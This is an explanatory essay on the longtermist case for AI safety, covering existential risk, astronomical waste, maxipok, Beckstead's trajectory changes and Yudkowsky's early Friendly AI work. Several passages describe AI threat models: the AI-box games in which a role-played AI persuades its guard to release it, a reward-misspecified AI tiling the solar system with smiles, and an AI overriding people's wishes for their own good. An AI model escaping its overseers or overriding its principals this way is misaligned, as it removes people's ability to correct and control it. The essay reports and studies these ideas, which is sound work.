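# The longtermist case for AI safety and its part in founding the field

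## Longtermism, existential risk and AI safety

Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities today. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Many of the field's founders and later funders feared that advanced AI could end humanity or permanently determine its course. They ranked this among the gravest dangers because the outcome would affect a vast number of future lives.

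The technology they had in mind was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The field's central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Early writers used the term "Friendly AI" for a benevolent AGI, one whose goals are good for people and stay good as it becomes more capable. The longtermist case is mostly about catastrophe, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls this part of the subject "AI existential safety", meaning the prevention of harms from AI that are morally at least as grave as human extinction.

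### The argument in five premises

The general case for longtermism usually has three premises. *Longtermism*, an essay by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists them: we should care how future lives go, there could be vast numbers of them, and people today can affect how the future goes. The longtermist case for AI safety adds a claim about one technology and depends on a further moral claim, that it is good for future people to exist at all.

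1. Future people count as much as present people.
2. There could be vastly many of them.
3. It is good that they exist.
4. Advanced AI may prevent them from existing, or ruin their lives.
5. Work done now can lower that risk.

If all five claims hold, work on AI safety may do more good than almost anything else a person could fund. Critics have disputed each one. Those who deny that future people count equally usually defend some form of discounting, on which a benefit counts for less the later it comes. Doubts about the number of future people concern how long civilisation is likely to last. Whether it is good that future people exist is a question for population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with the creation of lives. On AI, critics dispute how it ranks among other dangers and whether anything would be lost if it replaced humanity. Objections to the claim that present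 work can lower the risk concern tiny probabilities and how long the effects of any action last.

80,000 Hours illustrate equal counting with the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone leaves broken glass in a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. It seems to make no moral difference that the child did not exist when the glass was dropped. 80,000 Hours estimate the number of future people by assuming eight billion in each century of the next 500 million years, which comes to about forty quadrillion, against roughly 100 billion who have ever lived. Parfit's example does not support the third premise, however, because extinction would prevent future children from existing rather than wound them. One can think it wrong to wound a child who will live in any case without thinking that the world is better for having one more child in it.

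Longtermists compare a small chance of a great good with a near-certain modest one by using expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses insecticide-treated bednets as a benchmark. The nets save a life from malaria for about $4,000 on average, so $100 saves 0.025 lives in expectation. Suppose (the figures are invented) that another $100 would buy a one-in-a-million chance of averting a disaster that kills a million people. Its expected value is 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 life, forty times that of the bednets, although the donor will almost certainly achieve nothing.

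The argument for AI safety has the same form with a far larger number in it. The expected value of a piece of safety work, counting only its effect on future people, is roughly

Δp × N × v

where Δp is the amount by which the work lowers the probability of catastrophe, N is the number of future lives at stake, and v is the value at stake in each. Because the terms multiply, an enormous N can make up for a minute Δp. Nothing makes up for a zero. Someone who sees no value in bringing people into existence sets v at zero in the case of extinction, and no estimate of the size of the future will move them. (The deaths of people alive at the time are a separate loss, and a large one.)

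### Existential risk

The field took its central term from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, sorted risks by scope, from one person to all of humankind, and by intensity, from endurable to terminal. He reserved "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, and whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade both fall outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover from either. They would still fall under "global catastrophic risk", the wider term for any worldwide disaster, recoverable or not.

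Another of Parfit's comparisons, from 1984, shows why the line is drawn there. Bostrom (2013) quotes it at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, since civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

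Extinction is the plainest existential catastrophe, but there are others. Bostrom's later scheme has four classes, and he defines them by reference to technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives and never gets there.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
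- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

AI could bring about more than one of these. In 2002 Bostrom imagined someone telling a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. 80,000 Hours describe a different danger, a totalitarian world government that uses advanced technology to keep itself in power indefinitely. Billions of people and their descendants might live under it. The case for preventing this depends less on the third premise, because even a person who is indifferent to whether future people exist can object to a regime that makes life worse for those who will exist anyway.

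AI was not Bostrom's main concern when he devised the category of existential risk. He listed ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, ranking them roughly by probability and with little confidence. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. By "humanity" he meant intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species, which leaves open whether machines that outlived *Homo sapiens* would be humanity's end or its continuation.

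In this literature, "risk" refers to what it is reasonable to believe on the available evidence, since there are no statistics on existential catastrophes. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people who had to decide did not know this. Estimates of the danger from AI are also judgments based on the evidence available at the time.

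### Longtermism, strong longtermism and effective altruism

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism as the view that influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, possibly among others. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions made today. Greaves and MacAskill state it more exactly, as a claim about value. In the most important decision situations facing people today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, say 100 years from the decision. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or an individual should spend money that can go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. They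 also defend a parallel claim about what people ought to do.

Both claims are comparative. Greaves and MacAskill think the benefits available in the far future are many times larger than those available in the near future, though they don't consider the near-future benefits small. They judge options by what people can reasonably expect when they decide, not by how things turn out. In practice, a plain longtermist can in good conscience give most of her money to malaria nets, but a strong longtermist can do so only if nets are also among the best ways to improve the far future, which Greaves and MacAskill think unlikely.

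Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, were central to it. Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, in 2009, and MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours in 2011. Effective altruists hold that a stranger's distance in space does not reduce their claim to help, and longtermists extend this principle to distance in time. Effective altruists need not be longtermists, and many work on global poverty or the treatment of farm animals without adopting that view.

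### Older than its name

According to Steele's *Longtermism* (2022), MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" in 2017. He proposed it that October, after Ord and another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, had started discussions to find a better label. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay, describes Ord and MacAskill as taking up the term together, which is compatible with Steele's account.

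Until then the closest thing to a name had been something like "people interested in x-risk reduction". MacAskill found the phrase cumbersome and thought it described the wrong group. Someone who believes that extinction is likely this century, and that we can do a lot to prevent it, may want to do so purely for the sake of people now alive. Someone who cares about the far future may prefer to work on changing moral values or political institutions. MacAskill's first definition of "longtermism" was close to what is now called strong longtermism. He later used the word on its own for the milder view, partly because he expected far more people to accept it.

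The reasoning had been in print for well over a decade by then. Bostrom published his argument from the size of the future in 2003. Greaves and MacAskill name it as a precedent for their own, along with a 2013 work by Nick Beckstead, who held that doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory matters most.

The first AI safety organisation is older still. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 to build a benevolent AGI, two years before Bostrom's paper on existential risks and seventeen years before anyone proposed the word "longtermism". "Longtermist" is therefore a label applied to the founders in retrospect. It may fit some of what they valued, but it is not evidence that they started from the five premises.

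### Chronology, 2000 to 2026

Most of the dates for organisations here follow Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012 or 2013; histories differ.
- 2002–2003: Bostrom introduces the term "existential risk", then publishes his argument from the size of the future.
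- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford.
- 2009–2012: Effective altruism acquires its first institutions: Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and, in 2012, the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- 2014–2015: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brings the subject to a wide readership. The Future of Life Institute starts in 2014, and OpenAI follows in 2015 with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman.
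- 2016: Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving, makes AI safety a focus area.
- 2017: MacAskill proposes the word "longtermism". The Long-Term Future Fund, one of a set of EA funds, begins.
- 2019: The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes over grant-making with the money of Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the field since its early years.
- 2021: Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI staff found Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had also left OpenAI, founds the Alignment Research Center.
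- 2022: MacAskill publishes *What We Owe the Future* in August. The FTX Future Fund, a new and large donor, collapses in November along with the company FTX. OpenAI releases ChatGPT before the year is out.
- 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments create AI safety institutes.
- 2025: Oxford University Press publishes *Essays on Longtermism*, with both supporters and critics among its contributors.
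- 2026: 80,000 Hours, now fifteen years old, tells people choosing a career that the most pressing problems are mainly those that could arise from AI.

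## The first aim was to build a benevolent AGI

The Singularity Institute set out to build a superintelligence, and its founders wanted one soon. Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded it in 2000 with the Atkinses; Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur. The Institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When it gained charitable status in 2001, it announced that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement" the Singularity, in a notice carried by the Foresight Institute as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. By "Singularity" the founders meant the creation of minds more intelligent than ours, after which they thought nobody could predict the future. The Institute had modest funds. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's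 review of the tax filings, found a balance of about $32,000 at the end of 2004, and research grants that had gone to Yudkowsky himself.

### From haste to caution

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had already called for such an institute. He wanted it to build a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make further improvements. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the molecular scale, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He believed only a greater intelligence could reliably prevent that, so the AI had to come first. He was prepared to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the regulations if they passed, and he considered moving the project to Australia or China.

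Yudkowsky did not yet see the AI itself as the main danger. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he admitted that he had made a large philosophical mistake at sixteen and had not acknowledged the problem until he was twenty. He had thought that to get a Friendly AI, people only needed to build a powerful self-improving system and let it go. He reasoned that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence will discover them, and if there are none, no outcome is really worse than another. The gap in this argument is that a system might work out what is right and have no tendency to do it.

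Yudkowsky gave up this view in stages between 2000 and 2003. In 2001 he was still unsure whether a superintelligence could pursue a worthless goal, and he recommended Friendly design mainly as a precaution. He describes the final step in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). While writing a science-fiction story, he had invented a device that forces certain outcomes to happen, and he noticed that the device, natural selection and human intelligence all narrow the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. An AI of this kind has a model that predicts the results of its actions and a utility function, which assigns a value to each result. The same machinery steers towards a different future if it is given a different utility function, and nothing in the machinery favours human morality.

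He then re-examined an AI design he had made in 1997 and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use".

One reader objected at the time that not every mind works by maximising a utility function, and that a formalism's simplicity is no reason to build a mind that follows it. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not work that way. The objection limits how much the utility-maximising model explains, but his conclusion can still hold, because the danger requires only that *some* system could be both very capable and indifferent to people.

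### What "Friendly" meant

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, whether or not it has anything like the human instinct for friendship. He ruled out designs that depend on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, since a self-improving system would outgrow both, and he wrote that designers should assume they cannot hold it by force. He later tested part of this assumption with a game in which he played an AI locked in a box and a volunteer decided whether to release it. Between 2002 and 2005, he persuaded volunteers to release him at least three times. These games are weak evidence about machines, but they do count against relying on a human guard.

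Yudkowsky described an AI that would treat whatever its programmers wrote, even its own source code, as fallible evidence of what they believed to be right, rather than as instructions to obey. He imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly AI directing traffic would send cars down whichever side is in fact safer, whatever its programmers believed.

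Safeguards would therefore need the AI's consent, which Yudkowsky expected to get. He reasoned that a young AI would recommend precautions for another new and untested AI and, if it had no bias in its own favour, would recommend them for itself too. One precaution was a recorder that would copy the AI's reasoning, in readable form, to storage the AI could not alter. If a later version went wrong and began to consider deceiving its programmers, the recorder would already have captured the intention. An AI would consent for this reason only if it were roughly Friendly to begin with, so he wanted safeguards that would still work if that AI later changed.

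Three years later Yudkowsky proposed a different standard, the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. For humankind, the equivalent is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown closer to the people we would like to be. The AI would predict those wishes and act where people's wishes agree.

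Yudkowsky named several ways such a prediction could go wrong. A wish may be too uncertain to predict ("spread") or may contradict itself ("muddle"). It may also be at such a "distance" from the present person that they would not understand it even after an explanation. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's preferences as well as their numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If it found human wishes too chaotic to predict, it should stop and call a programmer. Two days after writing the rules about agreement, Yudkowsky demoted them to guesses about a pleasant future, and he warned that he might abandon the whole proposal within a year.

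The contrast with obedience is sharper here than in 2001. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the AI should do "what we want it to do and not what we tell it to". The proposal also goes beyond alignment in the usual sense, because an AI could do exactly what its makers intended and still act against what humanity would want on reflection.

This carries an obvious danger of paternalism. Yudkowsky thought a human helper should give way when a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people predict each other badly and like to interfere, but he did not think a vastly more capable machine should always do the same. If it warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted the wish because Fred insisted, that seemed to him little different from murder. Whether one accepts this depends largely on how accurate one expects the machine's predictions to be, and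 nobody had built a machine that could make them.

### A well-meant goal that goes wrong

Yudkowsky's example of a simpler goal was making people smile. Programmers want an AI to make people happy, but they cannot measure happiness directly, so they reward the AI for pictures of smiling humans. While the AI is weak, the easiest way for it to earn the reward may well be to please people, and the project looks like a success. Then it improves itself until it can rearrange matter on a large scale. Microscopic smiling faces satisfy its goal as well as living people do, and the solar system has room for far more of them. Still pursuing the goal that its training gave it, the AI converts the solar system into these faces, which kills everyone.

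A longer list of goals would not be enough either. As a simplification, Yudkowsky wrote human values as a sum of separate components:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

Here x is a possible outcome, and each term measures how well that outcome satisfies one human drive. The number 245 stands in for "hundreds". Suppose the programmers manage to copy ten of these terms into an AI, a little inaccurately, as V₁ to V₁₀. The AI maximises the sum of those ten, so it will give up any amount of the other 235 for a small gain in that sum. If the ten include safety and freedom from pain but leave out liberty, the AI may protect people by never letting them do anything. He thought this outcome unlikely in practice, since programmers careless enough to try it would probably make a cruder mistake first and kill everyone.

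### A guardian against other dangers

Yudkowsky (2006) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that a benevolent AGI would reduce existential risk in two ways. Friendly AI was a precaution against the catastrophe that a more-than-human AI might cause, and once it existed, its intelligence could also help humanity survive the other existential risks. The chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, reported Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start and allow for flaws in their own designs.

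Yudkowsky had worked out the guardian's role in more detail in 2001. He imagined a future in which many superintelligences each ran a separate society. The first problem was that sooner or later one of them would be an aggressor. To illustrate with invented figures, if each new superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance that 500 in a row were harmless would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The second was that perfect defences would stop an aggressor from conquering the rest, but would also protect a society whose rulers tortured its people. He therefore thought that a Friendly AI would probably become a single "operating system" for the whole solar system. It would let people do as they liked with their own share of matter until they tried something like turning it into a laser and aiming it at someone's house.

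Yudkowsky answered the objection that a system with that much power is itself a danger. He argued that people abuse power because evolution rewarded those who did, and that an artificial mind need not share the tendency. He also argued that if relying on a single system is in fact a mistake, a Friendly AI would discover this and choose several independent civilisations instead. Both answers assume that the builders have succeeded in making the AI benevolent. His later insight also weakens the point about corruption, since an optimiser with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous harm without any desire for power, and no rival would be left to stop it.

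The 2004 proposal partly addressed this difficulty. It gave the programmers no more say than anyone else, and the system could be rewritten or shut down if humanity was predicted to want that. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would approve or veto the predicted outcome before the AI was started. But he doubted that someone from the present could judge well, since an American in 1800 who was shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it over interracial marriage. He left the question open, and conceded that the programmers' choice of starting point would greatly affect the future whatever they intended.

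### How far the founding was longtermist

Some accounts trace the field to longtermism, and what Yudkowsky wrote in these years allows a test of the claim. It is evidence about him and only indirectly about the Atkinses. He gave at least four kinds of motive:

- Ending present suffering: in 2001 he summed up part of what Friendliness meant as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".
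- Personal survival: in 2004 he wrote that the rule by which you age, weaken and die was "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer".
- Transhumanist hope, the hope of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits: in 2001 he looked forward to "endless growth for every human being and the new beings we create".
- Future generations: in 2004 he said that he valued "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives; stars and galaxies become our cities".

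The evidence for personal survival is the weakest, because Yudkowsky objected to everyone's ageing and death, not only his own. The evidence for future generations is strong, and some of it is early. In *The Plan to Singularity* he defined failure as any event that destroys all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevents the Singularity for good. A war that killed billions would "probably count as at least a partial failure". Two years later Bostrom drew a similar distinction between existential catastrophes and recoverable ones.

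Yet he did not rest his case on the size of the future. He named "the six billions now in jeopardy" in the same passage as the octillions. He saw that the larger number might seem to outweigh the smaller, and answered that the people now alive carry the seed of everything that follows and that some of the key decisions are rightly theirs. He did not use the expected-value argument, which multiplies future lives by a probability. He didn't need it, because he hoped to see a superintelligence within about ten years and feared that nanotechnology might kill everyone first. Anyone who believed that had reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive, and concern for future people would have led them to the same work, so his writing cannot show which concern moved him more. Someone in 2000 who expected no danger until 2200 and worked on it anyway would be much better evidence for a longtermist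 founding. The documents support a weaker claim, that concern for the far future was one of several motives from the start.

### From building to calling for a halt

The Institute moved away from building AGI in several stages. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* traces the change through the Institute's official statements of purpose. In 2007 it was still "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". From 2010 it aimed to develop the theory of safe AI, create a research community, and make humanity more likely to survive future technology. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written while the organisation still had its old name, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that the founders had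 once hoped to start.

In 2013 the organisation changed its purpose to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. It listed building such an intelligence last of four activities, qualified by "as necessary". It had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and according to its *Transparency and Financials* it kept the name Singularity Institute until February 2013. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it concentrated on mathematics, including how a system can reason reliably when it is uncertain about logical facts. In 2018 it stopped publishing much of its research by default because it feared the results might help people build dangerous systems.

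In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and the next year he campaigned for a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI set up a team to work on technical governance questions in 2024. Calling for a halt did not require a new view of what the future is worth. Yudkowsky had already written in 2004 that without a technical solution the designers' intentions would make no difference to the outcome, and anyone who accepts that and doubts that a solution will come in time has a reason to want development stopped. In 2025 and 2026 MIRI called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Such a halt would need the kind of government control that Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, had once planned to evade.

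## The argument from the size of the future

### Parfit's two wars

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, thought that killing the last 1 per cent of people in a nuclear war would make a greater difference than killing the first 99 per cent, because it would end human history. Nearly five billion people were alive in 1984, so the first 99 per cent were more than 4.7 billion people and the last 1 per cent were fewer than fifty million. He compared the possible history of civilisation to a day, of which everything so far takes up a fraction of a second. If civilisation began 5,000 years ago and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that fraction is about 0.4 seconds.

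Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would say that extinction vastly reduces the possible sum of happiness. Other people see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would object because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. So a person can accept Parfit's ranking without believing that more happy people always make the world better.

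The ranking depends on the survivors of the 99 per cent war being able to rebuild. If they died out within a few generations, the two wars would end in much the same way. Parfit gave no figure for the difference. In a paper on population ethics, Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate that the war that kills everyone would be "something like a million times worse". Such an estimate requires counting the people who might have lived.

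### The cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by counting the lives lost if people settle space late, rather than those lost to extinction. Stars shine whether or not anyone uses their light, so if people with very advanced technology could live happily around most of them, each year before they arrive is a year of good lives that nobody gets to live. A civilisation that reaches its full size a century late loses a century of life at that size. If people live about a hundred years each, that is as many lives as the civilisation could support at once.

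Bostrom confined his estimate to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to have about 10¹³ stars. He then estimated how many people each star could support. For people who exist as computer simulations, he assumed that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ people per star. For biological people, he assumed ten billion per star, somewhat more than the Earth has now.

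| | Simulated people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last row follows from the one above it, since a century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds.

The larger estimate needs a contested claim about minds, that a computer simulating a brain in enough detail would have a person's experiences, as well as computers far beyond any that exist. A reader who rejects either is left with the biological estimate, which is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁵. Even that one assumes that people can travel between galaxies and make homes around ordinary stars. Both estimates concern lives worth living, and to treat their loss as a loss of value in proportion to their number, one needs the total view. On this view, an outcome is better the more well-being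 it contains in total, so adding good lives improves it. Bostrom was writing for utilitarians who hold it. (He added a variant for people who care only about those who exist anyway.)

### Speed and safety

Even on the biological estimate, a single day's delay loses more than eight million times as many lives as there have ever been. Although this seems to be a reason to hurry, Bostrom concluded that preventing extinction matters more than avoiding delay, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only part of it.

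Suppose that a safer path to advanced technology takes d years longer than a riskier one, and that it raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, to q. If humanity survives, the future lasts T years, and each year is worth the same. The safer path is better when

q × (T − d) > (q − 0.01) × T

which simplifies to d < 0.01 × T ÷ q. Let T be a billion years. If the safer path makes survival certain, so that q is 1, it is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. If q is only 0.5, the delay can be twice as long, because there is then less to lose by waiting. For any future longer than a billion years, one percentage point is therefore worth more than 10 million years of delay.

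The number of people alive in a given year does not appear in this formula because it would multiply both sides of the inequality and cancel. The conclusion about speed and safety depends on a long future, and the Earth alone might provide a billion years, so it holds without simulated minds or even a second inhabited planet. The huge populations matter when comparing the value of protecting the future with the value of helping people now.

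By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay in building AGI would lose at most one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future, so it would be worth accepting if it raised the chance of survival by more than that. This holds only if waiting brings no new danger. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought waiting was dangerous because he feared nanotechnology. Bostrom's argument does not refute him, since someone whose priority is to lower total risk should hurry if hurrying lowers it.

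Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, worked through a case of this kind. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers this century, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that a major nuclear war kills everyone. Suppose also that progress which gets us through the century a year sooner makes war between the powers 1 per cent less likely. Multiplying these four figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of 10⁻⁸. Beckstead put the expected length of the future at ten billion years or more, so this reduction adds at least 100 expected years, compared with the one year gained directly. He called the calculation speculative and acknowledged that someone else might produce one in which faster progress shortens the expected future by 100 years. He doubted that the effects on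 risk would happen to cancel out.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's advice in 2003 was to maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space. In his 2013 paper on existential risk he gave a more general rule of thumb, for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He called it "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. The expected value of the future can be written as

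p × V(OK) + (1 − p) × V(catastrophe)

where p is the probability of an OK outcome and V is the average value of each kind. If a catastrophe leaves almost nothing of value, the second term is close to zero. If nothing people do today would much change how good the OK outcomes are, V(OK) is fixed. Then p is the only thing left to improve, and maxipok follows.

Longtermists have since disputed whether V(OK) really is fixed, and Beckstead was among the first to do so.

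### Beckstead's thesis

Beckstead wrote his thesis in philosophy at Rutgers University while taking part in effective altruism. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, an interview on MIRI's website, introduced him as a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism who had been director of research at Giving What We Can and had just joined Bostrom's institute. His claim was that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. As Greaves and MacAskill note, he argued from somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom's total utilitarianism. There are four about value:

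- How well history goes is roughly the sum of how well each period goes, and what a period adds does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- A period in which people live good lives in a well-ordered society is better than an empty one.
- It makes no difference to a period's value when it occurs.
- An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

He also allowed for the possibility that humanity will not last. He thought it overconfident to give less than a 1 per cent chance that our descendants survive for a billion years. If they do, he gave at least another 1 per cent to their settling other star systems and lasting until the longest-lived stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. The expected length of the future is then at least

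0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion = 10 billion years

or 100 million centuries. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years. If future centuries are on average as good as this one, that is worth a hundred times as much as making the present century go twice as well.

In this comparison, Beckstead set aside what he called ripple effects. Curing a child's blindness also helps the parents, the school and everyone the child later works with, and these effects may spread for a long time. He thought they might be large enough to make ordinary good works important for the far future too. Of his overall case, he wrote, "I don't have great confidence in my thesis", though he thought most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

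### Changes short of catastrophe

Beckstead's main departure from Bostrom was the idea of a "trajectory change", a lasting alteration in how the world develops. Preventing extinction is an extreme example. He gave the United States Constitution as a smaller one, since its framers could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to change and still shapes policy. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb, by contrast, mostly brought progress forward, because someone else would have invented it later. Lasting changes in moral values or social norms might make the whole future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth better without preventing any catastrophe.

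Making the whole future 0.1% better adds as much expected value as raising the probability of survival by 0.1% of its current level. Preventing extinction would still add more value, but a smaller improvement may be much easier to achieve. Maxipok leaves out such improvements. Beckstead's rule of thumb was to produce good trajectory changes and avoid bad ones, whether or not they involve existential risk.

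Beckstead's rule is more defensible than maxipok but harder to use. People can list the main threats to human survival and look for ways to reduce each one, but trajectory changes are harder to foresee. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, for example. Beckstead thought that good trajectory changes might come from broad efforts to improve education, science and political institutions. He also thought reducing existential risk might be the most attractive way to shape the far future, because it can work even if people know very little about what that future will be like.

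In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord later gave a way to compare the options. He draws a curve showing how valuable humanity's existence is at each moment. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of an action is the area between the curve without the action and the curve with it. Avoiding extinction adds all the area after the date when extinction would have happened. Improving a lasting institution raises the curve slightly along its whole length.

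*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which following maxipok does harm. Terrorists have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1 per cent to zero. But the world government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and increases control over citizens, which makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If K is the value of the future when humanity survives without a world government, the expected value is 0.99K without one and 0.95K with one. A follower of maxipok would choose the world government and lose 0.04K in expected value.

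Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may fall into two fairly distinct groups, very good and very bad. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. If so, a 5 per cent loss would not last, and the example is unlikely. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects this kind of convergence after presenting a case for it. The argument is that people run out of selfish uses for extra money as they grow richer, so even those with a weak wish to do good might end up spending most of their wealth on it. But some people want more wealth than anyone else has, and others might fill the galaxy with temples to a god. An all-powerful dictator need not become good either, since he could understand what is right and not care, or choose not to find out.

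The dictator is a strong counterexample to inevitable convergence, though it doesn't show how likely such a future is. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an online essay on the same subject, argued that maxipok could still be a valuable heuristic even if its strong form is false.

The dispute affects which AI work counts as important. Both sides want to prevent a misaligned system from permanently taking power. *Beyond Existential Risk* also holds that values, institutions and shares of power could become permanent when AGI arrives. It recommends keeping any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI, and adding clauses that force governments to renew major treaties on digital minds and space. These measures might be worth taking even if they did not change the probability of catastrophe.

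### Discounting

A small discount rate defeats the argument from size. If a benefit counts for 5 per cent less with each year of delay, a civilisation that lasts for ever at a constant level is worth only about as much as twenty undiscounted years at that level. At 1 per cent, it is worth about a hundred. Billions of extra years in the far future add almost nothing to the total.

Parfit meant his example of the broken glass to show that such discounting is wrong. Beckstead calculated that at 5 per cent a year, an injury ten years from now counts for over a hundred times as much as the same injury 110 years from now. Some economists reply that most people do discount the future and that governments should do as their citizens wish. Parfit answered by distinguishing what a government should do once its people have decided from what the people should decide. Other economists object that without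 discounting we would have to sacrifice far too much for future generations. Beckstead thought this was a reason to limit how much morality can require of anyone, not to call a later injury less bad.

He accepted discounting future *money*, since resources invested now can grow. He also used his two 1 per cent estimates to reduce the value of the future to account for the chance that it never comes. He rejected only the idea that a benefit is worth less simply because it comes later, which few philosophers believe.

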